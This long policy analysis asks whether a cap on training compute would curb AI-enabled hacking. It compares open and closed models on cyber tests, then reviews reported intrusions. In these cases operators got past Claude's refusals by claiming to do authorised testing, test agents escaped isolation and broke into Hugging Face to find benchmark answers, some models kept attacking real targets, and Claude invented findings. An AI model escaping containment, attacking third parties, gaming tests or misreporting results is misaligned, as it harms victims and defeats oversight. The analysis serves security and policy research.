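In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was further behind the Opus models on a long attack than on short tasks. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months before it. On "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, so it treats the comparison on the long attack as weaker evidence. It also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because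 the model lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

The open models were also cheaper. A 100-million-token attempt at the long attack cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far. Safeguards hardly hindered the tests, and anyone who has a model's parameters can usually undo its training to refuse requests. AISI thinks its figures slightly understate the open models' abilities because it didn't try to optimise their performance.

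Tests by AISI's US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), agree fairly well. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also placed GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 at hacking. In general ability, it placed the model level with GPT-5.2, which is two months older than Opus 4.6. So the open model was, if anything, closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out in July 2026 and was the strongest open-weight model at hacking so far. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports these results:

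| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Last Ones", average step reached (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench, average score | 24% | 32% | – |
| ExploitBench, full exploits (of 41) | – | 0 | 20 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. It averaged 17 steps, close to the 16 that Opus 4.6 had reached in February. It was much further behind at writing exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine, where it made partial progress but never managed to run its own code.

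Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* shows a similar pattern. Kimi K3 was good at short technical tasks and was the first open-weight model to complete one of Irregular's multi-stage attacks, but it solved none of the FrontierCyber challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra later solved 86 of them. Irregular thinks Kimi K3's main weakness is reliability over long operations rather than knowledge of security. *Kimi K3 OpenAI Hugging Face stop calling them chatbots* relays an informal report of greater success, a security researcher's post that the model found and exploited a zero-day in Redis, a widely used database, in under half an hour.

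Browser engines seem especially hard for open models. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) left open models out of a comparison of effort with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 because they verified too few flaws.

GLM-5.3 has since narrowed the gap in exploit writing, but Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, still places it six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Barry's figure uses Epoch AI's cyber index, which consists mainly of exploit-writing tests, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the gap has widened since AISI's measurement. Open models may take longer to catch up on exploits than on other tasks.

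The columnist Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concludes from this progress that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". That is probably true of ordinary hacking, which doesn't require a frontier model, but less clearly true of the most difficult attacks. For those, a gap of several months between open and closed models matters when closed models are improving as fast as they did in 2026.

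The gap could also widen if developers deliberately limit the cyber skills of their open models. In October, Moonshot announced that it had removed cyber-related data from the training of its next open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping general coding skills. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) quotes the company as aiming not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". But anyone with enough chips can give a downloaded model the missing training, and GLM-5.3 is an example of how much a model can gain from further training.

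### Which abilities would remain at each level

The table gives estimates of the pre-training compute of five models discussed above, assuming each was trained on 15 trillion to 45 trillion tokens. The lower figure is about what DeepSeek-V3 used. Total training compute is probably higher than these estimates for models that had a lot of reasoning training afterwards.

| Model | Active parameters | Estimated FLOP | What it has done |
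|---|---|---|---|
| Antares-3B | 3 billion | 3–8 × 10²³ | Approached GPT-5.5 at locating flawed files |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3.6 billion | 3–10 × 10²³ | Found the FreeBSD flaw in 2 of 3 scans of the file |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 5.1 billion | 5–14 × 10²³ | Found it in 3 of 3 scans |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32 billion | 3–9 × 10²⁴ | Found ten Chrome zero-days with AgentFlow |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 0.9–2.8 × 10²⁵ | Completed "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts |

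A cap would have little effect on the discovery of vulnerabilities. With a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, developers could train models that find simple memory errors in large codebases. With a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, they could probably train a model like Kimi K2.5, which found serious flaws in one of the best-tested programs in the world. A cap would have to be far below any current proposal to change this.

Long intrusions seem to need more training compute. Kimi K3 is the only open-weight model known to have completed "The Last Ones", and its training probably took about 10²⁵ FLOP or somewhat more. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore have allowed it, but a cap of 10²⁵ might have prevented it. Writing hard exploits is the ability that a cap could most plausibly keep rare, because no open-weight model, even one of Kimi K3's size, has been shown to do it reliably.

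These abilities may not depend on scale, though. Kimi K3, a very large model, wrote no full exploits in the joint test, while GLM-5.3 improved without a larger base model. If Irregular is right that reliability is the main thing missing, more reinforcement learning might supply it in a much smaller model. Researchers could test this by giving models of several sizes the same training in long attacks and finding the smallest that still succeeds. Riegler and colleagues suggest a related experiment that varies model size while keeping the scaffold the same.

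Supporters of a cap can reasonably reply that small and open models may be capable partly because large closed ones exist. Researchers at the security firm Graphistry suspect that Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 on the outputs of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). If followers depend on such copying, a cap that stopped the leaders would eventually slow the followers too, though they could still catch up with the strongest models available when the cap took effect.

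## What the reported AI-run intrusions of 2025 and 2026 show

The case for a cap depends on what models can do in controlled tests, and also on whether a lack of skill holds real attackers back and whether AI models make up for it. Since the summer of 2025, AI companies and security researchers have reported a series of break-ins in which a model did much of the work. Spies, extortionists and at least one careless amateur were responsible for some of them. Others had no human attacker and happened when models that were being tested broke into real companies.

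### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming assistant. Over the next ten days it traced the activity, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified victims and authorities. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that "a handful" of these attempts succeeded.

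The operators had built a framework around Claude Code that divided each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a server or checking whether a password worked, and handed them to many copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also posed as employees of security firms testing defences. This got them past Claude's training to refuse harmful requests, although the sustained activity eventually exposed them.

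Each attack began when a person chose a target. Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for a flaw, wrote an exploit and checked that it worked. A person reviewed the result and decided when to move from scouting to attacking. Once inside, Claude collected passwords and certificates, tried them on other systems, and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People also decided whether to use stolen credentials to go deeper and which data to take. Anthropic thinks the group then passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying.

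Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It inferred this from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, which peaked at several operations a second, far too fast for a person giving instructions one by one. But Anthropic doesn't define a unit of work. In one of its examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes. At the midpoints of these ranges, people contributed only about 4% or 5% of the time. Their share would be much larger if work were measured by important decisions.

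Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as a secret discovery. The operators therefore had to check its claims, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### The dispute over Anthropic's account

China rejected Anthropic's accusation, according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). Many security specialists were sceptical of Anthropic's claims about automation. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* questions whether Anthropic had uncovered a largely autonomous attack. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* reports that independent researchers disputed the claim that the automation was unprecedented.

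Outsiders can't check Anthropic's account of GTG-1002. Companies that expose a hacking campaign usually publish indicators of compromise, such as the attackers' internet addresses or the fingerprints of their files, so that other organisations can search their own records for them. Anthropic published none in this case, and it didn't name the victims or explain how it traced the group to the Chinese state. That is a serious gap, though it doesn't make the account false. Anthropic has since published indicators for several newer cases, which should make those easier to check.

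Another objection is that the group used common tools, mostly open-source network scanners, password crackers and similar programs that any professional tester knows. To a sceptic, this suggests that little was new. Anthropic concludes, more worryingly, that other groups could easily copy an attack that needs no special tools. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity?* that independent analysts saw the novelty in the orchestration and the volume, which both sides could accept. GTG-1002 therefore made little use of difficult exploit writing, the ability that a cap could most plausibly keep rare.

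Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* quotes experts who disagreed about how autonomous the GTG-1002 operation was. Anthropic's summary describes a cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention", but the detailed account has people approving every major escalation. Both descriptions can be accurate if "largely" refers to the number of actions. Still, the intrusion wasn't autonomous in the strict sense, since the AI worked very fast but under occasional human supervision.

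Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it sells AI to security teams and used the report to recommend that they adopt it. But it was also admitting that spies had used its product successfully. The strongest evidence against the sceptics came several months later, and Anthropic didn't control it.

### Extortion in 2025 and Google's reports

Before GTG-1002, another attacker had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, sometimes of more than $500,000, according to an August 2025 report by Anthropic. This attacker got in through compromised VPNs, which let employees connect to a network from outside, so the model didn't have to find a way in. Anthropic later contrasted this case with GTG-1002 because people were still closely directing the extortion operation.

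In November 2025, Google reported that Russian state hackers had attacked Ukraine with malware that used an open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, to write commands while the malware was running. By the usual rule of thumb, training the model took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would have allowed it.

In May 2026, Google reported that hackers had used AI tools to develop a zero-day exploit for a planned mass attack, which Google says it stopped before it launched. Virtual Uncle's *Google Just Named OpenClaw in a Hacker Threat Report* identifies one of the tools as OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that can run on various models, so we still don't know which model was used. This case is closer than GTG-1002 to what a compute cap aimed at exploit writing would try to prevent, but without knowing the model, we can't tell which cap would have mattered.

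### The hacker with a stolen copy of Claude Code

In 2026, the owner of a hacked server found that the intruder was using it as a base for other attacks. The owner copied the intruder's working files and gave them to OALABS, a malware research group. The intruder had installed AI agents on the server itself, so the files included complete records of more than 1,000 sessions: his prompts, the tools the agents used, the models' written reasoning and every refusal.

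OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* identifies the models as Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, and reports that Claude did almost all of the hacking. The files document break-ins at 14 or more companies. The hacker gave vague instructions such as "recon this", and Claude worked out which services a target exposed, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote the exploit code and collected the data. It then wrote a report on each break-in, estimating what the stolen data might be worth.

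The attacker doesn't seem to have known much about hacking or hiding his identity. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), he asked Claude to help edit his CV, which included his full name and education. The records don't show that he made any money.

Claude refused nine times and Codex once. In most cases, the hacker got round the refusal by rewording his request and stressing that he was doing authorised security testing, much as GTG-1002's operators had. These records show that an attacker could get Claude Code to carry out most of a real break-in with a simple lie, though they don't confirm the GTG-1002 story. They are also the clearest evidence that a model can supply skill an attacker lacks.

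### The spread of the method in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and finds that every class of attacker the company investigated had adopted GTG-1002's way of working. Some attackers built their own frameworks, while others downloaded public ones such as PentAGI.

One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, had AI agents test whether security products detected its malware and modify it until they no longer did. Even GPT-6 Astra is weak at evading detection, but an attacker who can test against a copy of the defender's software can partly compensate by retrying. Evading the software in these tests does not mean the attacker could also get past a watchful security team.

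A single French-speaking activist targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations, and broke into at least 14 of them. The activist used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a common website system, and the exploit worked on at least four sites. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates ran AI agents around the clock to look for vulnerabilities in network equipment. One of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

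Anthropic concludes that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers mostly used stolen passwords, unpatched equipment, exposed services and phishing. Models reduced the human labour required by taking over scouting, writing tools and sorting data. In several of the most serious cases a person directed every step, so more autonomy didn't necessarily mean more damage.

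The attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its stronger Fable and Mythos models. The safeguards on the stronger models may have worked, attackers may have hidden their use of those models, or the cheaper models may have been good enough. Only the first explanation would be reassuring, and the report's evidence isn't enough to tell which is correct.

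### The intrusion at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a widely used website for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes many thousands of automated actions over a weekend. The intruder gained access to some internal datasets and credentials. The company had reported the attack to the police and didn't know whose model the intruder used.

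OpenAI (2026) reported five days later that the agents were its own. It had been testing them on ExploitGym, a set of exploit-writing tasks, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. They combined credentials left exposed online with new vulnerabilities in Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

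OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity in the test environment on 27 June, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. In early July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over an internal system. It closed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. A day later, the agents were on the internet again. They were inside Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI didn't realise until 20 July that its agents might be responsible.

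OpenAI attributes most of the intrusion to a research model that it never intended to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol. The research model was "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be especially persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through the difficult "Zero Energy" test, so failing such a test doesn't mean a model can't contribute to a real break-in.

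The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three intrusions into real organisations by three models: Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model. A configuration error had left the test machines connected to the internet, although the models' instructions said the models had no internet access. The models used basic methods such as guessing weak passwords. The two victims that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the intrusions.

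Anthropic had tried to limit Opus 4.7's hacking ability during training, but the model still got into a real company's database during a test in which it was supposed to be offline. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AISI reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of AISI's tests, in which the model had internet access by design.

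### Would a cap have prevented these intrusions?

Four questions help compare the cases: which model carried out the intrusion, what training compute cap would have ruled out that model, whether a weaker model would have been enough, and whether control over customers' accounts could have stopped the intrusion.

| Case | Model | Cap that would have excluded it | Weaker model enough? | Account controls enough? |
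|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Unnamed Claude model | 10²⁴ FLOP, perhaps 10²⁵ | Probably, with more human work | Partly: they ended the campaign but came late |
| Hacker in the OALABS files | Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex | 10²⁴, perhaps 10²⁵ | Probably | Identity checks no, monitoring perhaps |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | 10²⁴, perhaps 10²⁵ | For part of it | No |
| Anthropic's test incidents | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model | 10²⁴, perhaps 10²⁵; 10²⁶ perhaps for Mythos 5 | Probably for the simplest break-ins | No |

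The column on caps is partly guesswork, because the developers haven't published the training compute of these models. All of them almost certainly used more than 10²⁴ FLOP, since GPT-4 did in 2023. If Nesov's guesses are right, a cap of 10²⁶ would have allowed Opus 4.5 and 4.7. Judging by McCandlish's complaint that regulation missed the Hugging Face incident, the same cap wouldn't have stopped that incident either. It is unclear in every case whether a cap of 10²⁵ would have been low enough.

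When a cap is adopted matters as much as the level at which it is set. The GTG-1002 campaign had already ended when MIRI's draft agreement appeared in November 2025, and Anthropic released Opus 4.5 that same month. Even if states had adopted the draft at once, the hacker in the OALABS files could still have used Opus 4.5. The cap would probably have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI was still training the research model involved in 2026.

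GTG-1002 had experienced people and standard tools. With a weaker model, its people would have had to check more false results and make more decisions themselves, so the group would probably have attacked fewer targets. A cap would have helped somewhat by making the campaign more expensive, but a state can pay more.

The hacker in the OALABS files depended on his model much more, because he had little skill of his own. But OALABS thinks someone could probably repeat his attacks with a less restricted model, such as Moonshot's Kimi. That seems plausible for attacks on poorly protected companies, though OALABS didn't test it. A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP might therefore have denied him Opus 4.5 but left him an adequate replacement, Kimi K2.5, which was already available in early 2026.

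At Hugging Face, the stronger model does seem to have mattered. The research model carried out the main chain of the intrusion. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol repeated some of the steps, and one ran code on a Hugging Face server, but the server's permissions blocked its attempts to get much further. If the two models were of similar scale, the difference in capability came mostly from the kind of training, as with GLM-5.3, and a cap high enough to permit GPT-5.6 Sol might have permitted the research model too. But "scale" could refer to the number of parameters, in which case the extra training might have pushed the research model over a cap that counted compute from every stage of training.

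Anthropic's own monitoring of its customers detected GTG-1002, and the company cut off the group's access, but only after several break-ins. Requiring proof of employment might have exposed the operators' cover story sooner, unless the Chinese state had given them jobs at a real security firm.

Checking customers' identities would have done much less against the hacker in the OALABS files, because he had copied a web developer's entire Claude installation to his own server, and a check would have approved the developer. Monitoring for odd behaviour had a better chance, since the installation's use changed from designing websites to breaking into companies within weeks. The French-speaking activist also worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a paid service in the account holder's name. The discussion of vetted access considers how far vetting can be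 strengthened against such theft.

Another case supports restricting access to strong models. A Russian-speaking criminal stole keys from an AI company and attacked about thirty others in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic reports that every attempt failed.

**Intrusions without an attacker.** Account controls could not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI was running its own models on its own computers. Rules about release wouldn't have helped either, because OpenAI never planned to release the main model. A training cap is one of the few proposed measures that would have applied, because it takes effect before the developer has a finished model to test. This is the best argument for a cap that can be drawn from the case reports.

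This argument differs from the one about spies and criminals, in which a cap succeeds if it keeps hacking tools from attackers. To prevent another intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, a cap would have to stop developers from making models that break into other people's systems while pursuing an ordinary task. That problem is much closer to the loss of control that existing treaty proposals address, and it depends on how a model behaves as well as what it can do.

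In Anthropic's three incidents, the oldest model, Opus 4.7, recognised signs that its target was real and kept attacking, while the newest, the research model, stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. But if newer models do behave better, a cap that kept developers on older ones could work against its own purpose, unless it allowed enough further training to improve the older models' behaviour.

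Better containment is also a simpler remedy than a cap. Woodward and Rogoyski object to descriptions of OpenAI's models as having "gone rogue", because people had disabled the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. They see much of the near-term risk as a containment problem, which any organisation can work on without an international agreement. They are probably right in this case, since OpenAI could have stopped the test on 27 June and proper isolation would have protected Hugging Face whatever the model's training compute. A cap would be more useful against developers who repeatedly fail to contain their models, or who don't try.

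### Base rates, unseen attacks and what would have happened anyway

Reported cases are a poor sample of attacks. Anthropic says it chose its most notable cases rather than typical ones, and it sees only how people use Claude. OALABS had its records because one hacker put his agents on a server that somebody else controlled.

Cisco's security research group Talos has studied a larger collection of such records, which hackers exposed online by accident. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the collection includes hackers of all skill levels and that they mostly used closed models. Talos collected records left by Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, which all mainly give access to closed models. Its search will tend to miss people who run open-weight models with other software, and careful hackers of any sort. Heavy use of closed models would support a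 cap or account controls, since a few companies run those models, but this sample probably overstates that use.

Only one figure has a known denominator. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and six of them led to intrusions, or about one in 23,500. This rate is some evidence about accidents in testing, but it can't be applied to criminals, who choose real targets on purpose.

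No one knows how many intrusions go unnoticed. The two victims in Anthropic's review learned about theirs from Anthropic. If a criminal had used an open-weight model on private hardware instead, no AI company would have had logs to review. The list of published cases would look much the same whether such attacks were rare or common. For the same reason, the absence of a reported Mythos attack is weak evidence that none has occurred.

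It is hardest to establish what would have happened without AI. Anthropic suspects that affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for large data thefts, used Claude to break into companies and steal from their customers. The group was stealing data before it had Claude. Anthropic looks for differences in speed, scale and depth, and it has good examples of speed. In one case, the attackers went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. But Anthropic has no comparison group of similar criminals working without a model. Some of these victims would have lost their data anyway, perhaps a few weeks later.

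Anthropic reasons that AI reduces the cost of an attack while leaving the potential payoff about the same, so targets that used to be too small to bother with become worth attacking. If that is right, AI should raise the number of small organisations among the victims much more than the number of government ministries and large companies, which skilled groups were already attacking. Insurers and police forces could check this in their own figures. A cap would also protect small organisations less than it would protect these larger targets.

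## What a cap would do to attackers and to defenders

A compute cap keeps better models from criminals and spies, but also from the people who find and repair flaws in software. It makes the world safer only if attackers lose more from it than defenders do. That depends largely on how fast organisations can repair and update their software.

### From a discovered flaw to an installed fix

A software flaw stays dangerous until someone finds it and reports it to the maintainers, the maintainers release a fix, and the organisations that use the software install it. An attacker gains if they have a working exploit before an organisation installs the fix.

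Suppose the town library's website runs on a program with one hidden flaw. Security researchers find it after 100 days of searching. The maintainers need 20 days to release a fix, and the library takes another 40 to install it, so the flaw is gone on day 160. A criminal who is also searching has a working exploit on day 150, so the library is exposed for 10 days.

Now a better model lets both sides search twice as fast. The researchers find the flaw on day 50 and the criminal has an exploit on day 75. If writing and installing the fix still takes 60 days, the library is safe on day 110, after 35 days of exposure. If the model also halves that time to 30 days, the library is safe on day 80, after 5 days of exposure.

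In general, when both sides search s times faster, the exposure in days is

R − H / s

where R is the time needed to fix the flaw and install the fix, and H is the defenders' original head start, here 50 days. Faster searching shrinks the head start. If R stays the same, the exposure grows towards R, so attackers gain. If R shrinks as fast as the search time, defenders gain. Defenders also gain if the attackers had the head start, as a spy agency with a secret stock of zero-days does, because H is then negative.

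R can also get longer when people find more flaws. Maintainers who can fix 10 flaws a week have no backlog if they receive 8 reports a week. If they receive 20, the backlog grows by 10 a week, and after ten weeks a new report waits ten weeks for its turn.

A fix can also help attackers, because comparing the old version of a program with the new one shows where the flaw was, so they don't need to search for it. Greig (2026), in *Google*, describes a case from February in which an AI research agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Within four days of the announcement, Google saw one group of attackers exploiting the flaw. Five more groups followed within the week, so anyone who waited for the usual monthly update installed the fix too late.

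### How many flaws people found and fixed in 2026

Each publicly recorded flaw gets a number in a list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, or CVE. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another count had reached 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the rise to people using AI to search for flaws.

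Before June, Microsoft released an average of about 100 security fixes a month. Qualys' *Microsoft Patch Tuesday, September 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) gives 570 for July, 400 for August and 974 for September. Hinton's *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (2026) reports that October's release had 1,415 and that attackers had already exploited one of those flaws. Customers usually install many fixes in one update, so their work need not have grown fourteenfold with the number of fixes.

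Open-source projects, which often rely on volunteers, have had more trouble keeping up. Anthropic (2026) publishes figures for the flaws its models have found in such projects, many of them through Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. On 2 November they were:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
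| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers without an outside check, so some may be false alarms. It also knows of confirmed flaws that it hasn't yet had the capacity to report.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much more critical. It counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed, 15 of them new since early September, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 flaws had reached maintainers but were not marked as fixed.

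The larger figure, 629, is probably the better measure of repairs. According to *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), it includes flaws whose maintainers released a fix without answering the report, while 217 counts the flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger. Neither figure includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco found and fixed in their own products. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which gives it a reason to emphasize the contrast.

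Anthropic's figures also show a growing backlog. In May, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gave a total of 1,596 reported flaws, of which maintainers had fixed 97. Over the next 23 weeks, Anthropic sent about 150 reports a week and maintainers fixed about 23 a week. The number of reports without a known fix tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Assuming all of those reports are real, maintainers working at that pace would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if no more arrived.

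Many reported flaws are not real, and checking them takes time. Curl's maintainers spent hours on Mythos Preview's first five reports and confirmed one low-severity flaw. Anthropic later sent them 45 more reports. Of the first 34 they examined, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were low-severity and nine were still undecided. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report all but the most serious flaws in public, so that more volunteers can help.

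Checking flaws before reporting them seems to help a lot. Cornelißen runs a small AI-assisted project that reproduces each flaw before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. Those findings cover only 15 projects, and Cornelißen is describing his own work, but the result suggests that many maintainers will fix flaws if the reports are good.

Installing fixes, the last step, is getting slower. In Verizon's yearly study of data breaches, the median time to install a fix rose from 32 to 43 days (summarised in Tenable, 2026). Exploiting a vulnerability was the most common way attackers got in, accounting for 31% of the breaches.

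### How many of the flaws attackers exploited

VulnCheck puts the share of flaws that are exploited at about 1.4%, or 1,363 flaws by mid-November. The share was 2.7% in late 2023. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, calculates it by dividing the number of flaws newly listed as exploited by the number newly published in the same period. Many of the exploited flaws are therefore older, and attackers may still exploit more of this year's.

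A steady share of a rapidly growing total still means more exploited flaws. Three organisations keep separate lists, with different standards of evidence:

| List | Comparison | Published flaws | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | October 2026, year on year | up 105% | up 37% |
| Google | January to August 2026 | doubled over the period | 141, against 127 in all of 2025 |
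| VulnCheck | First half of 2026, against the previous six months | up 45% | up 10% |

Google's figures show a 67% rise in the monthly rate. VulnCheck's count may have grown faster since the summer. It listed 495 exploited flaws in the first half of the year, and if the November figure counts the same thing, it has added 868 in the four and a half months since, at more than twice the earlier monthly rate. That would make the reassuring first-half numbers a less useful guide to the second half.

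Attackers are also getting faster, though estimates of the change vary enormously. In Garrity's data, the median time from a flaw's publication to its listing as exploited fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in early 2026. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites an average that fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours in April 2026. An average like this exaggerates the change if it groups flaws by publication date, because only the fastest exploits of 2026's flaws could have appeared by April. Garrity groups flaws by the date they were listed as exploited, which mostly avoids this problem.

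### More searching or better models

If better models caused this year's surge in discoveries, a cap might hold back the next one. If the surge came mainly from many more people searching, a cap would do little, because they could keep searching with the models they have.

Better models certainly account for some of the improvement in finding flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models reproduced under 20% of the flaws in the CyberGym test at the beginning of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Open-source maintainers used to receive mostly worthless AI reports and now receive many good ones. Spending more on the models of early 2025 would probably have produced more worthless reports.

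But AI models could already find serious flaws before Mythos Preview. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as serious, equal to almost a fifth of the number of serious Firefox flaws it fixed in 2025.

The spring surge in serious flaws at the 21 organisations that Epoch AI tracked coincided with both a new model and much more spending, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Palo Alto Networks, one of Anthropic's partners, said that frontier models did a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. But the company was using several new models and searching much harder than before, so we can't separate the two causes there either.

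VulnCheck's count suggests that wider use mattered more for the total. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with 442 of the year's CVEs, about 0.5%. Even if Anthropic's partners found several times as many without crediting it, most of the year's CVEs came from other people, many of them presumably using ordinary models.

Curl is the closest available test of ability alone, because other AI tools had already searched it, and the stronger model found very little that they had missed. A better experiment would give an old and a new model the same budget on the same code and have people check the results. Until someone does this, the most likely explanation is that models became good enough by early 2026, and that wider use and spending then accounted for most of what followed.

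### Which side AI has helped more

Garrity thinks giving defenders advanced models is more likely to help them strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. Of the 1,061 flaws in his data that were publicly credited as AI discoveries, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the sample includes only reported flaws, not any that attackers found with AI and kept to themselves. It does show that AI-assisted research hasn't been giving attackers unusually useful flaws.

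IAPS is more pessimistic and expects defenders to fall behind because attackers have stronger incentives and fewer obstacles to automating their work. A criminal can run an agent on a network without asking anyone, while a hospital has to make sure an update won't stop its equipment. IAPS wrote before most of the year's figures came in, but the slower installation of fixes fits its argument. So does Google's finding that the rise in exploitation came mainly from attacks on flaws with published fixes rather than new zero-days. Google suspects attackers find it easier to have AI study a fix than to look for an unknown flaw.

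Both views could be right about different organisations. Unlike many other organisations, a company like Microsoft has a small R and gains from faster discovery, because it can write its own fixes and install them quickly.

### Time for hospitals, utilities and old devices

IAPS cites a survey of 150 organisations that run operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. Only 15% installed fixes monthly or more often. Almost half blamed a shortage of staff or expertise, and almost half worried about downtime. Some equipment is so old that its makers no longer issue fixes, in which case R is infinite.

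Better vulnerability discovery elsewhere can be almost entirely harmful to these organisations, because they can't install the fixes in time, while attackers can study them at once. This is a serious argument for a cap even if AI helps defenders on average, because a power cut or a closed emergency department can hurt people who had no say in how quickly the fixes were installed.

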